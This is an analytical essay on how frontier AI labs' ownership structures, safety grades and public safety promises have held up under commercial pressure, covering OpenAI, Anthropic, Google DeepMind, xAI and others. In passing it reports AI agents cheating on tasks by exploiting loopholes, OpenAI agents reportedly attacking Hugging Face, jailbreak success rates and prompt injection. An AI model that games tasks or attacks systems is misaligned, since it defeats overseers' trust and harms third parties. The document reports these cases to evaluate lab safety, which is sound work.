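The table shows some of these grades alongside SaferAI's framework scores and results from a newer test of how often AI agents cheat. The cheating rates come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

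| Lab | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade for existential safety | Framework score, July 2025 | Cheating rate, by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | 35% | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | 33% | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | 20% | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F | 22% | – |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 18% | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

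The letter grades make some gaps look larger or smaller than they are. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. OpenAI and Google DeepMind share a grade, although OpenAI scored higher. DeepSeek and Mistral, which aren't in the table, also failed.

The two labs founded as safer alternatives rank highest, but Google DeepMind, the developer OpenAI's founders distrusted, is close behind. Founders' motives may make only a modest difference, or Google may have improved because it had to compete with more careful labs. If the race to the top works well, the most careful lab should lose its lead as others copy it, so we can't tell from a small gap whether Anthropic had much influence.

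The gap between the top three labs (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and the rest is harder for defenders to explain. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported in December that this gap was growing, especially in risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Meta's grade has since risen from a D to a D+, while xAI's has fallen from a D to an F. Anthropic's example may have influenced OpenAI and Google, but it hasn't led the whole industry to adopt similar safety practices.

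The companies scored worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for preventing extreme outcomes such as losing control of AI. Fear of such outcomes was much of the reason for founding OpenAI and Anthropic. No company scored above a D+, and the reviewers called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". They also criticised Anthropic's military work, including a reported link between its technology and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amodei said he didn't know how the system had been used there.

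These grades partly measure openness, since ten of the 37 indicators concern what a company tells the public. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral didn't answer the survey. Mistral told AFP that the method doesn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. The institute stopped collecting evidence before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the grades don't reflect that attack.

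The institute is not a disinterested judge either. It campaigns for limits on AI, and one of its co-founders, Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big funding round. That is a reason to publish each reviewer's grades, though it doesn't show that the seven reviewers favoured Anthropic, which also came first in SaferAI's assessment.

Gray Swan tests what the models do, so a company can't improve its result by writing a better policy. In its cheating test, researchers give agents 25 ordinary scenarios and record how often the agents exploit a loophole instead of completing the task. OpenAI's lowest cheating rate was much lower than Anthropic's, but a model that rarely cheats at ordinary tasks might still do something dangerous in an unusual one.

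Results also vary widely between models, even from the same lab. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, while its newer Gemini 4 Neon did so in 8.0%. Gray Swan's single attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 6.2% of the time against Neon and 2.9% against GPT-6.2 Astra. But Google did best against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads. iAfrica reports that attacks on its Gemini 4 Argon succeeded within 15 attempts only 2.3% of the time. No lab leads on every test, which makes it harder for any founder to claim that hers is the safe one.

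iAfrica also reports that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Still, its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and the company developed some new benchmarks with Nvidia, which also makes AI models. Kolter hopes that the tracker will start a race to the top. If labs do compete for better scores, an outside tester will have produced some of the pressure that Anthropic's founders hoped to create by building a lab.

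### xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines

xAI was Musk's second attempt, after OpenAI, to create a better AI developer. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He registered xAI the same month and launched it in July. Its stated purpose was to understand the true nature of the universe. Musk argued that an AI with that aim would be safe because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. This is a hopeful guess about what a very capable AI would value, since a curious AI might find people interesting without treating them well.

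xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024, another $6 billion that December and $20 billion in January 2026. It built the Grok chatbot and a vast data centre in Memphis, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026. Its safety work has lagged far behind its spending. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it. It published a report on the model and a revised risk framework the following month. Perhaps the criticism helped, though xAI had already promised a framework at Seoul and missed its own deadline for finishing one.

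A year later, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team and no procedure connecting the danger thresholds in xAI's framework to decisions about releasing a model. SaferAI had scored that framework only two points below Google DeepMind's, so a framework alone is a poor guide to how a company behaves. xAI is the clearest case of a founder who warned about AI, started another lab and ended up with lower safety ratings than the companies he distrusted.

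Safe Superintelligence has tried to avoid the commercial pressure that changed OpenAI. Sutskever started it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised that safe superintelligence would be their only goal and only product, and said their business model would protect safety work from short-term commercial pressure. Investors gave them $1 billion in 2024 and another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion, although the company had nothing to sell. Gross left for Meta in mid-2025 and Sutskever became chief executive.

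By the end of 2025 the company had released no model and published no safety framework. It may have added less to the race than a lab that launches a new model every few months. But rivals can't copy safety practices they never see, so it has given up the main way a careful lab is supposed to influence them. Outsiders can't tell whether its research is safer than anyone else's, and the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade it. In November 2025 Sutskever said he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it can do. If he acts on that, his company will face more of the pressure he founded it to avoid.

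Thinking Machines Lab is a weaker example of a safer alternative, because its founders put access first. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched it in February 2025 to make AI easier to understand and customise as well as more capable. She raised $2 billion that July at a $12 billion valuation. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers adapt freely available models from other developers.

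The company promised to share code, data and good safety practice. The research it published in 2025 was mostly about making models' answers reproducible and training models more cheaply. This work could help safety researchers, but it helps anyone building products just as much. One co-founder left for Meta in October 2025, and two more went back to OpenAI in January 2026. When founders return to the labs they left, they take back what they learned, and their company may go on competing without them.

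## Can a lab's ownership structure protect its mission from its investors?

OpenAI and Anthropic needed far more money than people who shared their founders' fears about AI could give them. The founders therefore wrote unusual rules about who controls each company, hoping directors could turn down profit when earning it would be dangerous. Investors and staff have already put heavy pressure on OpenAI's rules. Anthropic's are newer, and the company changed them shortly before its shares began trading in November 2026.

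### How money acts on a lab's decisions

Anthropic's share prospectus shows how large the pressure is. By the end of June 2026 the company had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's commentary. But *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) reports that its computing commitments had reached nearly $900 billion by the time it listed. Even with the roughly $105 billion it raised in November from the listing and a private share sale, its cash would cover only about a quarter of those commitments. The rest has to come from customers or from new investors, who would expect revenue from customers to repay them.

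Some of the contracts run until 2036, but others cost a lot now. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised computers were running, which it expected in December 2026. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, more than half of the $17 billion Anthropic took in from customers in the third quarter. It must also pay for many cloud contracts "regardless of actual usage". A lab with these bills would struggle to sell less for a year in response to a worrying test result.

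Revenue also depends on having a new model that customers prefer. Anthropic's sales more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then grew by 45% in the third. TheZvi attributes part of the drop in growth to Claude models that people disliked and a competing OpenAI model that impressed them. He also interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its competitors unless it can use AI to build its next models. In September, Amodei had given this use of AI as a reason for slowing down.

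The people making these decisions own shares too. Anthropic's seven founders hold about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, and they sold more than 23 million shares in the offering for about $1.9 billion. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which makes personal greed a less likely motive. But each would still keep around $4 billion. A founder who cares about those charities also has a good reason to want a high share price, and so to care what investors think.

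A lab's ownership structure would matter less if its investors had to pay for any harm it caused. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage. Its shareholders could lose only what their shares were worth, so the remaining $8.5 trillion would fall on other people.

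Suppose that a precaution costs $50 billion and lowers the chance of this disaster by one percentage point. On average, it would save society $100 billion, twice what it costs. It would save the shareholders at most $15 billion, so a board that considered only their returns would reject it, even if no director was unusually selfish. A legal device that protects a mission has to let directors buy the precaution despite the loss to shareholders, and somebody has to make sure the directors want to buy it.

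### OpenAI's board and the five days in November 2023

OpenAI first tried to protect its mission by organizing as a nonprofit, whose directors chose their own successors and had no legal duty to make money for anyone. When OpenAI added a profit-making arm in 2019, the nonprofit board kept control of it, and the company capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first group. Any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap limited what investors could gain from a success as large as AGI, but they still had an incentive to seek as much profit as possible up to that limit.

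In November 2023 the board used its power to dismiss Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. He returned five days later. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held equity in a company worth more than $80 billion. Two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. Sutskever, who had voted with them but changed his mind within days, also lost his board seat.

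Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it still had influence over the directors after they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. It offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. The directors had the legal right to refuse to reinstate him, but they would have been left in charge of a company with almost no researchers. In practice, a board can dismiss a chief executive only if enough people are willing to work for the successor.

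The evidence that profit defeated safety in this crisis is weaker than it first appears. The directors accused Altman of not being candid with them but gave few details, so employees had little reason to take their side. OpenAI later commissioned a law firm to review the dismissal, and according to the company's summary, the decision did not arise from concerns about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI is an interested party, but nobody has identified a particular dangerous product that the board was trying to stop. Whatever the board's reasons, the crisis showed that investors and staff could reverse its most important decision.

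### The conversion, and the word "safely"

Altman's return left the nonprofit's legal powers in place, and the next challenge to them came in a funding agreement. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in late 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on the condition that the money would turn into debt unless the company restructured so that they could own shares without a cap on profits. A lab that needs a new funding round every year or so has to keep negotiating with investors who would rather give up less profit for its mission.

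OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, removing the caps on investors' returns. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors own the rest.

The nonprofit Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Gioino confuses owning shares with choosing directors when writing that it gave up 74% of its control. Under an agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. On paper, that duty is stricter than the one Anthropic's directors have.

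However, at the time of the conversion nearly the same people sat on both boards, so a Foundation director who thought the company was behaving recklessly would mostly have been judging decisions he or she had helped to make. The agreement can also change. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if the structure prevented OpenAI from listing at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. That is speculation, but investors obtained a new structure in much the same way after 2024.

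Around the same time, OpenAI shortened its mission statement. In its tax filings for 2022 and 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, released in November 2025, the mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the change and saw it as a sign that OpenAI now put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI said that the words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal".

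Some evidence supports OpenAI's explanation. Its 2018 Charter already described the mission in nearly the same words as the new filing, and the company still mentions safety when it discusses the mission online. "Safely" wasn't in every earlier filing, although those before 2022 did mention safe AI. The edit is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI suddenly changed its mind about safety.

Ebrahim also makes the more practical objection that if neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's mentions safety, it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it. The agreement with the attorneys general does mention safety, which partly makes up for this, but only those officials can enforce it.

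The other deleted phrase, which said that OpenAI was unconstrained by a need to generate financial return, is more revealing about the company. OpenAI had told the tax authorities this for years, but by the time it released the new filing, it had shareholders who could earn uncapped profits, and the old description would have been false.

### Who holds which vote at Anthropic

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. In 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who would gradually gain the power to choose most of its directors. The Trust's appointees became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, according to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston.

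For years critics doubted that the Trust could do anything investors disliked. The blog AI Lab Watch complained that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. According to a paper Fortune reported on in June 2026, Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's, but a supermajority of investors could still end the arrangement.

The first draft of Anthropic's prospectus left control with the Trust. A later draft added a single special share for the company's seven founders, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. Its weight adjusts if Anthropic issues more stock, so new shares can't dilute the founders' majority. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a founder who sells too many of their shares can lose any say in how the special share votes. Any four of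 the seven founders decide how it votes. If they can't agree, it generally votes in proportion to the public shareholders' votes, so ordinary investors could decide a matter if one founder left and the other six split evenly.

The table compares the main powers. The last row describes who can sue over the public mission, as opposed to fraud or a broken contract.

| | OpenAI before October 2025 | OpenAI since then | Anthropic since its listing |
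|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors? | The nonprofit's board chooses its own members | The Foundation | The Trust chooses four of seven; the founders' share decides the other three |
| What must directors weigh? | The mission | Mission and shareholders, but only the mission on safety | Mission, shareholders and other people the company affects |
| Who can sue over the mission? | State attorneys general | Attorneys general, and holders of 2% of the shares | Holders of $2 million of shares |

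Anthropic's trustees can't dismiss its chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They can replace the directors they appointed, and the new directors could then dismiss him. The Trust's directors hold four of the seven board seats, and Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of the other three, so all four of the Trust's directors would probably have to agree.

On TheZvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule Anthropic's Trust if they have the employees' support. Employees vote on such matters with a special class of shares, which Anthropic gives out almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. This gives more say to employees who have given up some personal gain, but they still work for the founders.

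Anthropic's newer arrangement protects its directors from outside investors better than the earlier one did, mainly by giving more power to insiders. The founders may well care more about AI safety than a pension fund would, but they are also some of the company's largest shareholders. A trust that is supposed to check them is less effective if they can help overrule it.

TheZvi also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its chair, Neil Shah, comes from global health, and its other members include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's new safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. They may be excellent judges of people and of risk in general,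 but if a model behaved strangely in a test, they would probably depend on Anthropic's researchers to tell them how serious it was.

If fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' share disappears. Public shareholders would then choose a minority of the board, and the Trust would still choose the majority. Investors who want more influence over Anthropic may therefore have to wait decades, by which time the important decisions about AGI might already have been made.

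### What the listing changed

Public shareholders received almost no power to win votes, but they can now sue much more easily. Delaware law lets stockholders sue if the directors of a public benefit corporation fail to balance its purposes. At a private company, they need to own at least 2% of the shares, which for Anthropic would have been worth about $30 billion at the offering price. At a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. A safety campaign with one rich donor or an investor who thinks the company spends too much on safety could buy that much.

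Either of them would find it hard to win. Directors satisfy the law if they are informed, have no personal interest in the decision, and choose something a sensible person could approve. They also owe no legal duty to the people the public purpose is supposed to help. So someone harmed by a model can't sue Anthropic for neglecting humanity's long-term benefit, though they may have other legal claims.

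Public benefit status therefore mostly gives directors discretion. They can spend money on safety without much fear of a successful lawsuit, and they can also decide that rapid growth serves humanity best. Anthropic strengthens that discretion by warning investors in its prospectus that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, so shareholders cannot easily claim they expected otherwise.

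The company says it has given up some opportunities. In the draft described by The Straits Times, for example, it says it chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. It probably lost some customers that way. But much of its revenue comes from programmers, and a company short of computing power might have concentrated on them for purely commercial reasons.

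Investors can put pressure on Anthropic without voting. The Legal 500 describes a schedule that lets employees and early investors sell their shares in stages, with some of the largest stages tied to earnings announcements. The founders may sell a portion after the first-quarter results. A disappointing quarter could cost thousands of employees money just as they plan to sell. Anthropic also pays staff partly in shares and hopes to borrow more cheaply in future, so a lower share price would make it harder to hire and to pay for computers.

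Early evidence suggests that investors are more receptive to safety than Anthropic's founders might have feared. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public benefit status could make some investors discount the stock. Anthropic sold its shares for $83, above the $70 to $78 it had hoped for. WPXI reported that the price rose by 15.9% on 30 November, when Amodei announced that he was delaying the next model's training by at least six weeks.

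Investors might have been responding to something else that day, and we can't know what the shares would have sold for under an ordinary structure. Six weeks is also a short delay for a company that expects to sell AI for decades. We can't infer much from the price about what shareholders would do if Anthropic proposed to wait two years.

### Could it happen again?

During the OpenAI crisis, anxious investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it couldn't. He could point out that Anthropic's directors, unlike OpenAI's, had duties to shareholders. This difference was more reassuring to investors than to anyone who hoped the board would one day act against them.

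Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic as it designed the Trust, was less certain. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, she says she could see a similar crisis happening at Anthropic. If the four directors appointed by the Trust dismissed the chief executive because he wanted to release a model they thought too dangerous, the founders couldn't use their 50.1% to remove those directors. But the founders could ask the staff to help them overrule the Trust, or to leave with them, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do.

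Anthropic's business partners could also put pressure on it. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, but they rent Anthropic its computers, and online marketplaces run by them and other partners bring in about 48% of its revenue. This gives them bargaining power similar to what Microsoft had over OpenAI in 2023, and the new share classes do nothing to reduce it.

Suppose the chief executive instead wants to hold the model back and investors want him to release it. At an ordinary company the investors could try to replace the board, but at Anthropic they would lose any vote that the founders opposed, and the Trust's directors would have no reason to help them. The structure is much better at protecting a cautious chief executive than at restraining a reckless one. That will reassure people who trust the founders, but not those who think founders are poor judges of their own caution, because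 restraining a reckless chief executive still depends on the founders.

### Does safety pay for itself?

If customers preferred safer labs, investors would want safety too, and the legal devices would matter less. Amodei argues roughly this. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he said in late 2025 that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that these qualities also help avoid disaster. Anthropic has grown greatly by selling to businesses, so he must be at least partly right about what they will buy.

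It is harder to tell how much of that growth came from safety. During the crisis of November 2023, companies that had built everything on OpenAI's GPT-4 looked for a second supplier they could be sure would stay in business, and Anthropic benefited. But customers seem to value reliability only when the model is also one of the best. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, when its models compared badly with OpenAI's, even though the company had not become less careful.

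Lawsuits and a bad reputation can also make harm expensive. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had tried to raise the subject. A lab's managers might spend more on prevention to avoid a similar bill. But Meta's settlement came long after the warnings, and a company can learn from a settlement only if it survives the accident that led to it.

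Insurers could in principle act sooner, by charging careless labs more or refusing to cover them until they improved. They do something similar with ships and factories. But Anthropic expects that it might not find an insurer for the worst AI accidents, in which case it couldn't lower its premium by being more careful, because it wouldn't have one.

Commercial rewards are strongest for safety that a customer can notice. A bank will pay extra for a model that doesn't leak its records or cheat on a task. It gains very little from the model's refusal to help a stranger design a virus, because the bank bears little of the harm and could buy from a rival that takes fewer precautions. Anthropic's founders worried most about harm to people other than the customer, and to prevent it the company still depends on directors who are willing to spend money that no customer will repay.

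## Which safety promises held when they became costly?

Directors who are willing to spend money on safety can say in advance when they will. The labs have made several such promises since 2018, and some have become expensive or inconvenient to keep.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The company would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

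Keeping this promise could end OpenAI's business. Its researchers would help a rival build AGI first, and its investors would own shares in a company that had given up the goal they funded. The promise is also unusually relevant to race dynamics because keeping it would leave one fewer lab in the race. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's 2023 plan, cited the clause as one way the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

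OpenAI has never announced that the condition was met. Suppose its leaders decided that Anthropic had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. They could still say that OpenAI's own chance was 65%, so Anthropic wouldn't get there first, or that Anthropic wasn't careful enough to deserve help. Because OpenAI makes these judgements itself, outsiders can't show that it has broken the promise, and it's hard to describe a situation that would force it to admit the promise applied.

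The clause survived OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, and the Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026. But none of the five principles that Altman (2026) listed for OpenAI in *Our principles* includes a promise to stop competing. In the nearest passage, he expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could cover more situations than the Charter's clause, including a pause by several labs at once, but it doesn't specify what would trigger the collaboration or say that OpenAI would ever let somebody else win.

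Altman says OpenAI must be ready to update its positions as it learns, and he promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he doesn't mention the clause. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* compared the two documents and saw a shift in focus from safety towards economic benefits. The clause may still stand, because omitting a promise from a new document doesn't cancel it, but Altman could easily clarify this.

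### A fifth of the computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. That compute would be unavailable for training products or serving customers, at a time when ChatGPT was growing fast.

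The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers, about 25 people, to other teams. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people who knew the team's work, all of whom said it had never received anything close to the promised share. Managers also routinely refused its requests for extra chips between the quarterly budgets. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

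Whether OpenAI broke its pledge depends partly on how it planned to spread the computing power over four years, which it never explained. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned when it would get its share. If the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 is counted as 100 units, the pledge comes to 20. OpenAI could have supplied five units a year, or one unit a year for three years and 17 in the last. Under either schedule, the team would have received far less than 20 units before it closed, and OpenAI could still claim to be on track because the four years don't end until July 2027.

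The pledge also covers a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grows. If OpenAI now has ten times as much as in July 2023, a fifth of the old amount is only 2% of the new one. Many people, including five senators, took the pledge to mean 20% of all the company's computing power. In the summer of 2024, the senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*, 2024).

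OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). Altman then posted that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV's article of the same title. Critics called this rewriting history, because OpenAI had made the pledge when it announced one particular team.

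The original announcement partly supports OpenAI's reading, since it said that many teams would contribute. But it promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, which is narrower than "safety efforts", a term that could include stopping today's chatbot from insulting people. Even on OpenAI's reading, its managers mistreated the team that the company had called its "chief basic research bet". Five of Kahn's sources said the shortages got worse after Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023, but another said they had existed from the start, so it's hard to blame them on that crisis or on a sudden turn towards profit.

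OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing how much computing power each kind of safety work had used. It didn't comment to Kahn, and it made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said the company had never done so and would remove the provision. While the threat lasted, the people who knew whether OpenAI was keeping its promise had a strong financial reason not to say.

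### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment if its models advanced faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. It would then have to stop building better models, perhaps for months, while its rivals carried on and it kept paying for its computers.

Anthropic followed the policy in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its tests couldn't rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon, so it turned on stronger security and new filters. The filters cost money to run and sometimes block harmless questions. Eight days before the release, though, Anthropic had made the policy easier to follow. Version 2.2 narrowed the security requirement so that the company no longer had to guard against theft by some employees with access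 to the systems that run its models.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. The board approved it unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, relaying a TIME report. Anthropic now commits to matching or surpassing its competitors' safety efforts. It will delay development only if it is leading the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. The lead changes so frequently that Anthropic could often say it wasn't leading.

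Anthropic's main justification is that a lab that pauses alone falls behind and may not make anyone safer, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from GovAI. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He points out that earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have thought the company was committing to pause even if other developers didn't, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

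His concession matters because Anthropic benefited from the impression. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* quotes TIME as saying that Anthropic's leaders had for years touted the promise as evidence that they would withstand market pressure. Critics reasonably feel that the company took credit for a firm promise and then pointed to its caveats. Still, nobody has shown that the old rule required a pause in February 2026, so Anthropic may not have broken the promise before abandoning it.

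Version 3.0 is stronger in some respects. Anthropic must now publish regular reports on the risks from its models and a roadmap of its safety goals, and outsiders will review some of the reports. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. By July the policy had reached version 3.4. These changes make it easier to find out whether Anthropic is behaving dangerously, but they don't oblige it to stop if it is. Anthropic also writes its own roadmap. In April it reported meeting a goal to launch a set of ambitious research projects, which is much easier than halting a training run.

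### Google's and xAI's safety reports

In July 2023 Google and six other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including a promise to publish a report on every significant new model they released to the public, covering the safety tests they had carried out. This is a small burden compared with a pause. A few employees have to write up results the company should already have, and a launch may have to wait until they finish.

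Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the best models in the world, on 25 March 2025 without a report. It published a six-page summary three weeks later. Google said that the March release was experimental and that it had planned to publish a report once the model was generally available. Critics replied that millions of people could already use the model. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its promises from the Seoul summit.

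The dispute is about what counts as a release. A company may reasonably want to test a model before writing a full report, but if it can call a product "experimental" even when anyone can use it, it can postpone the report indefinitely. xAI's deadline was not ambiguous. In February 2025 it said it would revise its draft safety framework within three months, and it took six. Neither delay would have saved much money, so neither looks like a company putting profit ahead of safety. Disorganisation or a lack of regard for paperwork would explain them just as well.

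### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The most expensive promise Anthropic kept restricted what its customers could do. Its contract with the US Defense Department, worth up to $200 million, ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a person deciding to. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the 27th to agree to allow every lawful use. He threatened to label it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally gives to companies with links to foreign adversaries.

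Amodei refused the day before the deadline, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth applied the label, which could also drive away private customers that work for the military. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said it contained similar limits.

Anthropic sued, and its executives told the court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government was probably punishing Anthropic illegally for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law. Both rulings were preliminary and didn't settle the case.

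Amodei argued that current models aren't reliable enough to control weapons on their own and that mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. Defense officials answered that they had no plans for either use and that a private supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military can carry out. Some critics of military AI thought Anthropic's refusal was too narrow because it was willing to do most other military work.

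Refusing may have hurt Anthropic less than it seemed to. The contract was worth at most about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and the company's app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart just after the refusal. But Amodei took a serious risk to keep the two restrictions, because he had to decide before he knew how customers or judges would react.

Anthropic had published version 3.0 of its scaling policy three days before the deadline, and Enterprise AI World put both events in one headline. But the company doesn't seem to have weakened its policy to please the government. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, and dropping a promise to pause wouldn't have given Hegseth anything he was asking for.

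### What the kept promises had in common

For each promise, the table shows whether anyone could tell when it applied, who could check it, and whether rivals had made the same promise.

| Promise | Clear test? | Who could check? | Rivals bound too? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: stop and assist | No | OpenAI | No | Never invoked |
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power | An amount but no timetable | OpenAI | No | The team got far less; the period ends in July 2027 |
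| Anthropic: pause without safeguards | Partly | Mostly Anthropic | No | Removed in February 2026 |
| Anthropic: stronger safeguards for Opus 4 | Partly | Mostly Anthropic | No | Kept, after it narrowed one requirement |
| Google: report on each major model | Partly | Anyone | Yes, voluntarily | About three weeks late |
| xAI: revise its framework | Yes, a date | Anyone | No | About three months late |
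| Anthropic: limits on military use | Yes | The customer | No | Kept |

Seven well-known promises are too few to prove what makes a promise last, but they do count against the idea that labs keep promises only when their rivals are bound too. Anthropic kept its limits on military use while OpenAI took the business. Google was late with its reports even though its rivals had made the same promise.

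A promise seems more likely to hold when breaking it takes one visible decision. Anthropic's managers couldn't have given up the military limits quietly, because they would have had to sign new terms that the customer was publicly demanding, and their staff would have found out the same day. OpenAI's managers could fall short of their pledge on computing power by turning down one request at a time, with no single refusal breaking it.

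A clear test helps less if the company itself judges the result. OpenAI's rules require it to pause development if a model reaches its most dangerous category without adequate safeguards. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that experts thought the models involved might already have reached that category. OpenAI did pause some of its work in the following weeks. But it decides for itself which category a model belongs in, and outside experts can only say that a model "may" have reached the most dangerous one.

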